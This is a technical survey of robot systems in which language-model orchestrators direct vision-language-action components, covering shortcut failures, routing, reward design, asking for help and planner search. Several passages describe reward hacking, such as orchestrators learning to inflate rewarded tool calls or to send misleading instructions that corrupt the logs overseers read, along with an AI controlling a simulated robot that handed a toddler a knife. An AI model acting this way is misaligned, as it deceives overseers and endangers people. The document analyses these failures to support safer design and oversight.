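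Three of the six VLAs in the study, including OpenVLA-OFT, followed the scene. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, went to the place where the requested object had been in training. These three would pass a test that checks only whether the movement changes with the instruction, so the test also has to check where the arm goes.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar problem, found using a benchmark called BeTTER. In a simulated coffee-making task, the robot had to grasp one of two objects, so a guess would be right half the time. The instruction identified the object either by position (top or bottom) or by colour (red or blue). The training data included all the objects and locations, but not these combinations of instruction and layout.

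Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6 grasped the correct object in 100% of trials when the instruction identified it by position, and in 5% when the instruction identified it by colour. A model that ignored colour words would have scored about 50%, so the words did affect its choice, but they led it towards the wrong object. In training, "red" had gone with a downward movement, and the model still moved down when the red object was at the top. Being-H0.5 scored 100% on "top" and 30% on "bottom", apparently because it tended to choose the upper object whatever the instruction. π0.5 scored between 35% and 70% and often stopped early.

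BeTTER also tested whether models could recombine learned steps, as they must when an orchestrator plans new sequences. The models had learned to pack a burger and then fries, and a burger and then a drink. When told to pack fries and then a drink, π0.5 succeeded in 5% of trials, GR00T-N1.6 in 15% and Being-H0.5 in none, compared with 40% to 75% on the training sequences. The models tended to start with the burger, as in every demonstration.

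In another version, training always began with two burgers on the table. When the test began with one, the models went straight to the fries, as if they had already packed a burger. An orchestrator could send one step at a time so that the component doesn't have to keep track of the sequence, but the component might still choose its next movement based on what is left on the table.

### Prohibitions and changes of plan

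Adding "not" to an instruction may have no effect on what a component does. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) gave OpenVLA instructions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove" in the scene shared by LIBERO-Goal's tasks. The model carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 trials (79%) and stalled in the other 25. It completed ordinary instructions at about the same rate (78%).

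This model needed the words to choose among ten tasks, so it had not learned to ignore language altogether. But none of its ten training instructions contained a negation, so training had not taught it to respond to "not". The test covered bans on whole tasks but not limits on how to do a task, such as keeping water off a laptop while rinsing a mug. Still, the result gives engineers little reason to rely on instructions that set such limits without testing them.

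Srivastava and Aqlan also changed the instruction while the robot was moving. OpenVLA followed the new instruction in 35% of 285 trials, stalled in 163 and completed a wrong task in 23. Compliance ranged from none of 24 trials to all 24, depending on the pair of tasks, and it fell when the change came later. *RoboThink* (2026), which describes a system where a language-model agent directs a policy, explains that the policy can follow a new instruction only from familiar states, and that states in the middle of the wrong task are unfamiliar. A sensible test therefore includes corrections at several points during the movement as well as new requests at the start.

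### Wrong goal, weak grounding or lack of skill

If a robot is told to pick up the bowl but picks up the mug, it may have learned the wrong goal. It may also have weak grounding, meaning it cannot reliably connect the word "bowl" to the bowl in the image. Or it may not know how to pick up the bowl and so fall back on a movement it knows.

To help separate these explanations, Fang and colleagues repeated 15 of their tasks without the object that the robot had learned to pick up. The share of trials in which π0.5 touched the requested object rose from 39.3% to 68.5%, and its success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The old object therefore accounted for a large part of the failures. In about 14% of the trials without it, the robot touched the requested object but did not finish the task, which suggests a lack of skill. In the 31.5% where it never touched the requested object, the cause could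 be weak grounding or a lack of skill.

Moving an object slightly shows whether the robot is still competent. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) classified 381 trials of π0.5 with altered scenes or requests. In 69%, the robot followed a behaviour from training, and in 27% it followed the changed requirement at least approximately. When the researchers moved the target by 10 centimetres, the arm adjusted. In all nine tests where they both swapped and shifted the objects, the robot accurately tracked whichever object stood where the target used to be. It could see and grasp well enough to handle the shift, but it pursued the wrong object.

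This fits goal misgeneralization, except that the model learned from correct demonstrations instead of a correct reward. Srivastava and Aqlan use the term for OpenVLA's behaviour. The clearest case is OpenVLA-OFT, which completed the old task in 78.6% of trials on LIBERO-CF. Fang and colleagues measured success on both the proxy and the intended goal, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did in their mazes, so clumsiness alone cannot explain the result. The term fits poorly for the 163 trials in which OpenVLA stalled after the instruction changed, because a stalled robot isn't competently pursuing any visible goal.

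The same wrong movement can have different causes in different models. Zhang, Li and colleagues swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. Both π0 and π0.5 mostly returned to the old position, but the internal link between the object's name and the image followed the object to its new position only in π0.5. By a strict count, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. This fell to zero when the researchers blocked the route by which the instruction affects movement through the image, and rose to 64 when they instead blocked the route by which it affects movement directly. π0.5 could therefore partly locate the object, but it usually went to a remembered position instead. With either route blocked, π0 never reached the moved object, which suggests weak grounding, meaning that it only weakly connects the object's name to the object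 in the image.

When the direct route was blocked in the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials. No test in those scenes could have revealed the conflict, because the object was in the location the model had memorized.

### Strengthening the instruction while the robot runs

Fang and colleagues propose counterfactual action guidance, which needs no change to the original model. At each step, the system predicts one set of movements with the instruction, a_cond, and another without it, a_uncond. It then exaggerates the difference:

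a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond)

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary prediction. Suppose the scene alone would send the arm 10 centimetres left, towards the mug, and adding the request for the bowl reduces this to 4 centimetres. With ω at 1.5, the arm moves 1 centimetre left, and with ω at 3, it moves 8 centimetres right. If the instruction makes no difference to the prediction, changing ω has no effect. Large values of ω also make movements less accurate.

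On LIBERO-CF, guidance raised π0.5's success from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained image-only model supplied a_uncond. The version with the separate model cut completion of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%, but the robot still did the old task more often than the new one. On a real arm, it raised success by an average of 17.2 points. Each prediction took about 130 milliseconds instead of 80.

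Guidance can also worsen performance, because it strengthens every effect of the instruction, including the shortcut to a remembered place. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the version without a separate image-only model on π0.5. With guidance, π0.5 reached a relocated soup can in 5 of 50 trials, compared with 21 without guidance. It mostly grasped the butter that was now in the can's old place. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%.

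The paper's method strengthens the route through the image and suppresses the direct route. On a set of tasks with swapped objects, it raised the success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%, and it kept a 95.2% success rate on the original tasks. It could not help with tasks involving a bottle of barbecue sauce, because the model showed little link between that name and the object.

### Changing what the model learns from

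Given this mechanism, an obvious remedy is to demonstrate several tasks in each scene, but success was low when Hou and Zhao fine-tuned π0.5 on several tasks. Fine-tuning on a single new instruction in a familiar scene raised success from 3.75% to 90%, but a model trained on one task can memorize it without using the words of the instruction. With five new tasks and one original task, success on the new ones was 28%. With 16 new tasks from three parts of LIBERO, it was 6.2%, down from 26.2% before this training.

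These figures do not form a clear trend, because the tasks differed and some results come from as few as five trials per task. Still, adding instructions does not always help. Success on the five new tasks fell from 28% to 4% when 40 original tasks were added, so the balance of the data may matter as much as its variety.

Fang and colleagues had better results on a real robot with very few extra demonstrations. Each scene had 20 demonstrations of its main task. Across four alternative tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 with one demonstration of each, and 22 with two. Adding guidance raised these counts to 8, 20 and 30. Two demonstrations take little effort to collect, so a team can reasonably try adding them first for any request that its orchestrator is likely to make.

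LangForce is designed to make better use of existing demonstrations. During training, it compares a prediction from the image alone with one that also uses the instruction, and favours internal action representations from which the instruction can be inferred. On four simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. A real robot arm succeeded in 9 of 30 trials with blocks of an unfamiliar colour, up from 2.

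In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) changed the training data for π0.5 in three ways. They inserted distracting objects into the wrist camera's images without changing the correct movement. They wrote more detailed instructions that specified the object, its position and the operation. They added recordings of random and failed movements, relabelled with what the robot actually did, such as "move the empty gripper left and open it".

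The new training raised success from 42% to 84% in 50 real pick-and-place trials, while doubling the ordinary demonstrations raised it only to 48%. A distractor near the wrist camera drew the model away in 68% of special trials before the new training and in 20% after it. The share of trials in which the robot lifted its gripper after grasping nothing fell from 82% to 24%.

PerturBot is weaker evidence about the scene shortcut. Each scene contained six objects and three containers from a pool of 100 items, so a scene rarely indicated the task. The original model already selected the requested object in 88% of target-selection trials, and PerturBot raised this to 90%. The original model may have done well because its training scenes were so varied.

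The same work offers a test that does not require moving a robot. For each recorded scene, researchers make some edits that should leave the action unchanged, such as a paraphrase, and others that should change it by a known amount, such as naming another object. If R is the average unwanted change, on a scale from 0 to 1, and S is the share of the required change that the model makes, the score is

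GF = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A model that ignores its instructions has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores zero. PerturBot raised the average score for language edits from 0.24 to 0.57, still well short of 1. Across 36 saved models, the overall score predicted failures caused by shortcuts better than task success did, with rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.31. A team could run such a test on every new version of a component before testing it on hardware.

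### Whether reinforcement helps

When every training scene has only one task, a policy trained by reinforcement learning can ignore the instruction and still earn the full reward. Imitation learning has the same problem. If a scene instead has ten equally common tasks and the reward depends on doing the instructed one, a policy that ignores the instruction can succeed only a tenth of the time, so training strongly favors policies that use it.

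The best direct comparison is encouraging but limited. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenVLA in simulation, either with reinforcement learning or on up to 64,000 demonstrations. The reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it. The two versions did about equally well in training conditions, but the one trained with reinforcement learning did 42.6% better with unfamiliar objects and tables. It was also better at picking one of two objects when those objects were new.

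Better instruction following is only one possible reason. Liu, Gao and colleagues suggest that the component learned through trial and error to grasp in a way that depends less on the type of object, which would be a gain in skill. They did not report how often each version picked up the wrong object because of cues in the scene.

Other work does not settle whether reinforcement learning makes a model rely more on its instructions. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), it raised success from 70.8% to 73.7% in the simulator used for this training, and from 25.7% to 26.6% on tasks with moving objects, but success rates alone cannot show why. *Z-1* (2026) notes that some reinforcement learning methods freeze the part of the model that processes images and language, which makes training more stable but limits how much it can fix grounding failures. None of these experiments included the same counterfactual instruction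 test before and after reinforcement learning, which would be the simplest way to find out.

Reinforcement learning can also train the sender of the instructions. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps the VLA and learns which instructions to send it, since VLAs often handle simple physical instructions better than complex ones. This could make a hybrid system more successful without making it easier to oversee. If "red" makes an arm move down, a sender trained only on success might use "red" for any object low on the table, which would make the instruction log misleading.

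### What a correct plan is worth

A reviewer who finds no fault in the orchestrator's plan has checked only part of the system. On LIBERO-CF, the robot completed the requested task 13.2% of the time, even though every instruction to π0.5 was correct. If an orchestrator sent the right instruction in 90% of such cases, and the component never succeeded without it, overall success would be about 11.9%. Raising the orchestrator's accuracy to 99% would increase it to 13.1%.

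LIBERO-CF was designed to bring out this failure, so ordinary use will often look better. Months of logs in which actions match instructions can mislead a reviewer, because the scenes may have suggested the right task anyway. The rates come from openly available models and may not apply to closed ones such as Gemini Robotics 2.5.

A team should record how often the component follows each subgoal when the scene suggests something else, and compare the object the robot touched with the one named in the instruction. Srivastava and Aqlan recommend enforcing prohibitions outside the instruction, for example with a gate like the one that protects the laptop.

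## Deciding what to delegate and when to ask a person

Before an orchestrator sends a subgoal, it must either choose a component to receive it or ask a person a question and wait for the answer. Most current systems use some estimate of each component's chance of success to decide. But the estimate can be wrong, and even a correct one doesn't account for whether anyone wants the robot to do the task.

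### SayCan's rule

When Google's researchers built SayCan in 2022, the language model could not see the room. If someone asked for help with a spilled drink, it might suggest a vacuum cleaner in a kitchen that had none. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, therefore restricted it to a list of skills and scored each skill with two probabilities:

score = p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ)

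Here i is the request and ℓ is the short description of a skill, such as "find a sponge". The first factor is the language model's probability that the skill is the right next step. The second, which the skill's value function provides, is the probability that the robot will complete the skill from its current state s. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, adds it to the plan and scores the skills again, until "done" has the highest score.

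Suppose someone spills tea, and the sponge is wedged behind the tap:

| Skill | Chance that it is the right step | Estimated chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe with the sponge | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Wipe with the cloth | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The language model scores the sponge higher, but the robot takes the cloth because it is more likely to succeed with the cloth, which is how the rule should work. On 101 real kitchen tasks, the system performed nearly twice as well with the value functions as without them.

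Suppose the value function overestimates the sponge skill and gives it 0.9. The score rises to 0.45 and the system chooses the sponge, although the real chance of useful progress is still 0.20. The error is in the component's estimate of its own ability, not in the language model's judgment, and a reviewer who reads the plan will find nothing odd about wiping up tea with a sponge. Any estimate above 0.54 would have changed the plan.

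Choosing the highest score also favours skills whose chance of success is overestimated. If ten equally suitable skills each succeed half the time, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, the chance that at least one estimate is 0.7 is 99.9%. The robot will therefore nearly always choose a skill that looks better than it is. Ahn and colleagues proposed 551 skills for their robot, so there are many chances for such errors to occur.

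The value functions were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if at least two of three people who watched a video agreed that the robot had done what the instruction asked, and 0 otherwise. The value then equals the probability of success, if training does not discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a skill that always succeeds after 10 steps would have a value of 0.90, and one that takes 50 steps would have a value of 0.61. The orchestrator would then prefer quick skills to slow ones that are just as reliable.

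The policies that moved the arm were trained by either imitation or reinforcement learning. Imitation gave higher success rates at the time, but the value functions still came from reinforcement learning, so an estimate could describe a different policy from the one that carried out the skill. Engineers can check for this by finding the logged calls with an estimate near 0.9 and counting how many succeeded. If only 40% did, the estimates need correcting before the orchestrator uses them. Engineers should count successes with an independent measure, for the same reasons that apply to any reward.

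A subtler problem is that Ahn and colleagues justify the multiplication by assuming that a skill that fails makes no progress. The rule therefore treats a harmful failure the same as a robot that never moved. In a kitchen, a clumsy grab for the sponge may knock a glass into the sink, which is worse than not trying.

### Feasible does not mean permitted

If the cloth on the counter is someone's silk scarf, the score for wiping with it does not change. The value function estimates whether the robot can wipe with it, and the language model's probability reflects permission only as far as the request and the model's general knowledge suggest it. Better estimates of success would not help, since the robot might succeed at wiping with the scarf and ruin it.

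Adding a third probability for permission would not be safe either. Suppose wiping with the scarf scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.95 for success, and the system estimates a 0.5 chance that the scarf's owner would allow it. The product is about 0.43, which is still higher than the score of any other option in the kitchen. The system should instead use permission to decide which skills are on the list before it scores them. If permission is in doubt, the robot can ask or leave the scarf alone.

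Current language models often identify acceptable behavior in text but fail to act on it when they control a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, both in written hypotheticals and in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always harmless in text, but with the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the rate does not predict what would happen in ordinary homes. The models often misunderstood their surroundings, which suggests that a permission check based only on the orchestrator's view of the scene can miss the toddler.

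### Routing by capability

In current systems, the orchestrator usually learns from practice what each component is good at, and rarely multiplies two probabilities. *Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work to account for a weakness of VLAs, which can grasp well but often go to a remembered place. Counterfactual tests also show this weakness.

The orchestrator in Harness VLA is a coding agent, such as Codex or Claude Code, that chooses from seven movement commands. Six run ordinary control programs that need no training, for actions such as moving the gripper to a point, turning the wrist or letting go. The seventh runs a VLA in short bursts, and the orchestrator uses it for tasks where contact matters, such as grasping an irregular object, inserting something or opening a drawer. In kitchens, two more commands drive the robot's base.

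If a bowl has moved, the orchestrator locates it with a depth camera, and a control program brings the gripper near it. The VLA takes over only for the grasp, so it has less opportunity to head for the bowl's old position. The orchestrator also sets a condition for stopping the VLA. If the gripper closes on nothing, the orchestrator can move the arm back and try again from a better angle.

The orchestrator works out when to use each command by practising on one version of a task, with unlimited resets. It saves the sequence that worked, but replaces the coordinates with instructions to find the object again. A second memory holds lessons for all tasks, such as how to recognize an empty grasp or a false report of success. In the tests, the orchestrator could use both memories but could not reset the scene.

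This made almost no difference on the standard LIBERO tasks, where the system succeeded in 96.0% of 400 trials, compared with 95.3% for the same VLA alone. But when the researchers changed the instructions or swapped the objects' positions, the system beat the strongest comparable method by 38.6 percentage points. On the kitchen benchmark RoboCasa365, it did so by 27.1 points. The VLA in the LIBERO tests was a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on demonstrations, so these results apply only indirectly to reward-trained components.

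A much larger study, *Toward Agentic Robotics* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026), suggests that this way of dividing work applies widely. It ran more than 470,000 simulated episodes with six language models and 15 robot policies, mostly VLAs. In its main design, the language model writes a Python program for each task before the test. While the robot works, the program uses the camera images and the state of the gripper to determine when to call the VLA and when to use a control program.

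The programs that worked best routed by capability. On tasks the VLA had trained for, they passed the work straight to it in nearly all the episodes they solved. When a task required memory or reasoning, they guided the VLA with subgoals, and when objects had moved, they could switch to control programs. These are some of the success rates with programs written by Claude Opus 5.5:

| Benchmark | What it tests | VLA alone | With the program |
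|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Familiar tasks | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| LIBERO-PRO | Changed objects, wording, positions and tasks | 58.6% | 95.4% |
| RoboMME | Memory of earlier events | 50.0% | 89.7% |
| VLABench | Language and common sense | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| RoboCasa365, fixed base | Kitchen tasks | 29.1% | 37.6% |

The RoboMME row compares two versions of the VLA, because the one that performed best alone was not the one that took subgoals.

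The best route also depends on the orchestrator and the sensors. On LIBERO-PRO, programs written by the weaker models Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 benefited from calling the VLA, while Opus did better with control programs that used 3D positions. Those programs needed accurate depth measurements, whereas the VLA could tolerate small errors. A team that replaces its language model or depth camera should therefore test its routing again, even if the trained components that the model directs stay the same.

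On long kitchen tasks, calling the language model step by step only after a sign of failure worked as well as calling it for every subgoal, and used 42% fewer tokens. More than half of the episodes finished without any call. Other designs keep the language model more closely involved. In *VoLo* (2026), for example, it monitors each movement and can switch tools partway through.

### What measured success overlooks

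In Lai and colleagues' study, the language model revised its program after each round of failures, and the researchers kept a revision only if it raised the success rate during practice without major setbacks elsewhere. Success rose from 50.3% to 88.9% in four rounds. The check was useful because unchecked revisions made results worse on one benchmark. But it would also accept a revision that succeeds slightly more often by dragging a cup across a laptop, unless the definition of success rules that out.

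Robot policies often complete a task but break safety rules while doing it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) summarizes results from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks recordings of simulated robots against written safety rules. Policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. In simulated kitchens, 38% to 56% of successful attempts broke at least one rule.

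Accounting for safety violations can reverse the choice between components. Suppose one component succeeds 95% of the time and breaks a safety rule in 25% of its attempts, while another succeeds 88% of the time and breaks a rule in 3%. If violations are equally common in successes and failures, the first component completes the task safely in about 71% of attempts and the second in about 85%. A router that compares only success rates will always choose the first.

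A success rate also depends on the situations in which it was measured. The VLA π0.5, for example, nearly always succeeds on standard LIBERO tasks but usually fails on LIBERO-CF, which sets new tasks in the same scenes. A router that chooses the VLA because the scene is familiar may therefore send an unusual request to the component most likely to ignore it. The harness should record a separate success rate for each combination of scene and subgoal. If it has no measurements for a combination, it should record the rate as unknown rather than reuse the rate from other tasks in that scene.

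Small samples are another source of error. A component with a true success rate of 80% will succeed in at least 18 of 20 trials about one time in five, so a team that compares many components on 20 trials each will probably find one that looks better than it is. Once the router starts sending that component most of the work, new results will correct its record, but only after the robot has made mistakes. If a component looks worse than it is, the router stops using it, so its record may never be corrected.

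### Orchestrators trained on outcome and cost

An orchestrator can also learn through reinforcement learning which components to choose. The clearest examples so far are software agents that answer questions and operate databases, and many of their components are other language models. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to direct web search, programs that run code, specialized models and larger general models such as GPT-5.

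Part of the motivation for training an orchestrator was that untrained ones chose badly. GPT-5 sent most of its work to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while the small model Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5. The trained model scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. On a test of function calls, it used GPT-5 in only about 40% of its steps. These models are from 2025, but the reward is still instructive because it shows exactly what such an orchestrator learns to optimize.

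For each attempt τ, training records how often the orchestrator called each tool, whether it solved the task, what the attempt cost and how long it took. It puts each figure on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to other attempts at the same task, with lower cost and shorter time counting as better. These figures form a list M(τ). A second list, P, contains weights from 0 to 1 that express what the user prefers. The reward is

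R(τ) = M(τ) · P if the attempt solved the task, and 0 otherwise

Training calculates the reward by multiplying each figure by its weight and adding up the results. Among successful attempts, the orchestrator earns more for those that cost less and finish faster, so training pushes it to stop calling GPT-5 for simple arithmetic.

The effect of the preferences is less obvious. Some users prefer a search of local files to a web search, to protect their privacy. Suppose the weights are 1 for local search, 1 for solving the task, 0.5 for low cost and 0 for everything else, and the orchestrator makes three attempts:

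| Attempt | Local searches | Cost | Solved? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 cents | Yes | 1.83 |
| B | 6 | 3 cents | Yes | 2.38 |
| C | 0 | 6 cents | No | 0 |

B gets a higher reward than A for the same result because it made four extra searches. The user wanted local search in place of web search, but the reward increases with the number of local searches. This is a form of reward flooding, and only the weights on cost and time limit it.

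The weights also cannot be used to ban a tool, since none can be negative. With a weight of 0, a web search has no direct effect on the reward, even if it sends private information to another company. If the search helps to solve the task, training will encourage it. The safe way to forbid a tool is to remove it from the list that the orchestrator receives. This is practical because Su and colleagues varied the available tools from task to task during training.

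The test for whether a task was solved matters just as much. For one set of tasks, Su and colleagues compared the final database with the one that a correct sequence of calls would have produced. They also checked that the orchestrator had changed the right entries and mentioned the required information. These checks can catch an unwanted change to a record, but they would not catch an agent that read someone else's record, because reading doesn't change the database.

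This reward also discourages refusal. A failed attempt and a refusal both earn 0, so any attempt that might succeed earns more on average than refusing, whatever damage a failure would do. The researchers also removed generated tasks that could be solved without taking any action. That was a sensible way to exclude trivial exercises, but it probably also removed cases where the right response was to do nothing. A robot's orchestrator trained the same way would have little reason to leave a wedged sponge alone.

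The orchestrator's information about its tools can also be wrong. When a tool is itself a language model, another model writes its description after seeing the tool's results on ten sampled tasks. If the tool happened to do well on those ten, the description will overstate its ability, which has the same effect as SayCan's overestimated sponge. Rewards can correct this for tools that appear often in training, but the orchestrator may have only the description to judge a new tool by.

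*E³-Orch* (2026) describes an orchestrator rewarded for performance, low cost and plans that are complete and executable. Like a feasible skill, an executable plan may still be one the system isn't permitted to carry out. Training changes only the orchestrator and treats its components as a fixed part of the environment. The orchestrator can therefore learn to work around a component's weaknesses, but it can also learn to exploit the component's quirks, like a sender that uses "red" to make an arm move down.

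### When a question is worth asking

The orchestrator can also ask a person for help, but people are usually its slowest and most expensive resource. A robot that asks about every cup is safe in one sense, but its owner will soon turn the questions off. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that requests for help should be judged together with response time and the burden on people.

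If the reward penalizes questions but not mistakes, the orchestrator learns to guess. Say a robot picks the right cloth 85% of the time on its own and 98% of the time after asking, and each question carries a penalty of 0.2 on a scale where success is worth 1. With no penalty for mistakes, guessing is worth 0.85 and asking is worth 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78, so the robot guesses. If a wrong choice ruins a scarf and carries a penalty of 5, guessing is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, and asking is worth 0.98 − 0.02 × 5 − 0.20 = 0.68. Because the consequences differ while the robot's uncertainty stays the same, a fixed confidence threshold for all tasks will make it ask too often when mistakes are minor or too rarely when they are serious.

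A system that is unsure whether to act has options besides asking a person. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a prudent decision as a choice between proceeding, proceeding more cautiously, gathering information, asking and refusing, with a preference for reversible actions when uncertainty is high. For example, a robot that cannot tell whether an item is a cloth or a scarf could check the label before asking a person.

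### A guarantee for asking

All this requires a sensible measure of uncertainty, and a language model's own probabilities may be too high or too low. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when those probabilities are good enough to act on. It works in four steps:

1. The team collects example situations and labels the correct next action in each. The language model sees the possible actions as a multiple-choice question and gives each one a probability.
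2. For each example, the team computes an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action.
3. The team chooses an acceptable error rate, ε, and sorts the N scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one action remains, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks a person.

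With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.25. When the model gives the cloth 0.48, the sponge 0.41 and the towel 0.08, two actions remain and the robot asks which to use. When the model gives the sponge 0.85 and the cloth 0.10, only the sponge remains, so the robot picks it up.

The method guarantees that, at least 90% of the time, the actions the robot keeps include the correct one. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its error score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than the 90th-lowest of the earlier scores is at least 90%. This holds even if the language model is poorly calibrated, but a poor model leaves more actions on the list, so the robot asks for help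 more often.

However, the argument depends on the new situation resembling the examples. A different household can break this assumption, and so can a new orchestrator, because the old threshold came from another model's probabilities. In either case, the team would have to label new examples and recalculate q. The multiple-choice list also has to contain a correct answer, so it should include a "none of these" option.

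The 90% figure is an average over situations. If nine in ten situations are ordinary and the robot keeps the correct action in 95% of those, it reaches 90% overall even if it keeps the correct action in only 45% of the unusual ones. The situations with the scarf may be the unusual ones. A team can set a separate threshold for tasks where mistakes are serious if it has enough labelled examples of those tasks.

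The guarantee also does not mean that the robot is right in 90% of the cases where it acts without asking. If it asks half the time and all its errors fall in the other half, it is wrong in 20% of the cases where nobody checks. Reliability also falls over longer tasks. Five steps that are each 90% reliable all succeed only 59% of the time if their errors are independent, so Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences of steps.

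The guarantee also covers only the choice of action. It does not ensure that the person answers the question correctly or that the component carries out the action. Whether an action is permitted affects the calculation only through the labels. If the people who labelled the examples counted any absorbent object as a correct choice, the robot can wipe up the tea with the scarf and stay within its error rate.

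### Testing refusals and questions

Google DeepMind introduced a benchmark for these decisions, ASIMOV-Agentic, together with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It tests whether the orchestrator directs a VLA safely, which a score for the VLA alone cannot show. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists four abilities:

- refusing tasks that violate the robot's operating constraints;
- triggering an intervention, such as a protective stop, when hardware fails or a person comes too close;
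- keeping infeasible or unfamiliar tasks away from the VLA when confidence is low;
- asking a person for help when the instruction is ambiguous or the scene is uncertain.

Unlike SayCan's rule, the benchmark separates whether an action is permitted from whether it is feasible. It also has the orchestrator judge feasibility instead of the component. This avoids relying on a component's inflated estimate of its own ability, but the orchestrator then needs its own evidence of what the VLA can do. The component's and orchestrator's judgements of feasibility could be compared in the log, and a large disagreement would be a good reason to ask a person.

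A team that runs such tests on its own system should include requests that are safe, feasible and clear, because an orchestrator can score perfectly on forbidden and impossible tasks by refusing everything, and can catch every ambiguity by always asking. Measuring two rates together is useful, such as how often the robot asks when it should and how often it asks unnecessarily.

Parada describes Gemini Robotics ER 2 as Google's safest robotics model at launch in following safety constraints and handling people nearby. These skills have their own benchmarks, so the claim does not show how well the model judges whether a task is feasible or when to ask for help. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind refers to a safety technical report for the new tests and tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport.

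Earlier results give reason for caution. *ARC* (2026) reports that in ASIMOV-2.0, an older version of the benchmark, every leading model tested violated at least 30% of constraints when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. Those models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

*ARC* also notes that a benchmark does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. No general test contains the rule that this scarf is not a cloth, or that the robot must stay out of the study. Someone has to write such rules for each home or factory, and the harness can then enforce them with gates, as in the safety layer that *LEASH* (2026) describes. The orchestrator should still receive the rules so that it can plan around them instead of repeatedly proposing tasks that the gates will reject.

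## Checking plans made by world models and game-playing engines

Some components return a plan instead of a movement. A planner with a world model might propose a path for a robot's arm, and a game engine might propose a move. The orchestrator or a person must then decide whether to act on it. The plan usually has a high predicted score, but that is weaker evidence of a good plan than it seems, because the planner chose the plan for its score.

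### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

A planner with a world model picks the simulated sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward. Suppose it compares 100 ways of carrying a full cup of tea across the kitchen, all equally good in reality, and each prediction has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner will pick the plan with the most positive error, so it will overestimate the chosen plan's reward by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. With 10 plans the figure would be about 1.5, and with 10,000 about 3.9.

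The overestimate does no harm here because any of the plans would do, but it matters when plans differ. If their true values vary as much as the errors do, only half of the chosen plan's apparent lead over the average plan is real. As a search narrows to plans that are all fairly good, their true values differ less and the errors have more influence on which plan is chosen.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this ruins a plan. They used published world models trained on recordings to predict future camera images in compressed form. No language model directed the planning, and all the tasks were simulated. In one task, called Wall, an agent had to pass through a door and reach the position shown in a goal image. A standard planner proposed 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the best predicted results (roughly, those closest to the goal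 image), and proposed 300 more like them, repeating this process for 30 rounds. The researchers tried out the planner's current plan after every round.

Success on 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling between rounds 11 and 30, even as success declined. On average, 85% of the predicted difference between two candidate plans was real at round 10, but only 44% was real by round 20.

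Tian and colleagues traced the problem to a mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions, so the world model predicted half the actual change in position. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. The mistake still led the search to favour actions that were too large.

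The model's predictions barely distinguished failing plans from successful ones. Given one of each, the predicted cost identified the failure 51% of the time, which is about chance. Nearly all the failing plans had predicted endings that resembled real training images. An orchestrator that inspected those endings would have seen an agent at its goal.

Some planners rarely replace a plan that works with one that fails. In seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on 8% or fewer.

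### What repairs a planner

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on Wall, each without letting the agent replan:

| Method | Success of the final plan |
|---|---|
| Standard planner, 30 rounds | 39% |
| Three times as many candidate plans | 45% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Search stopped at its best round | 56% |
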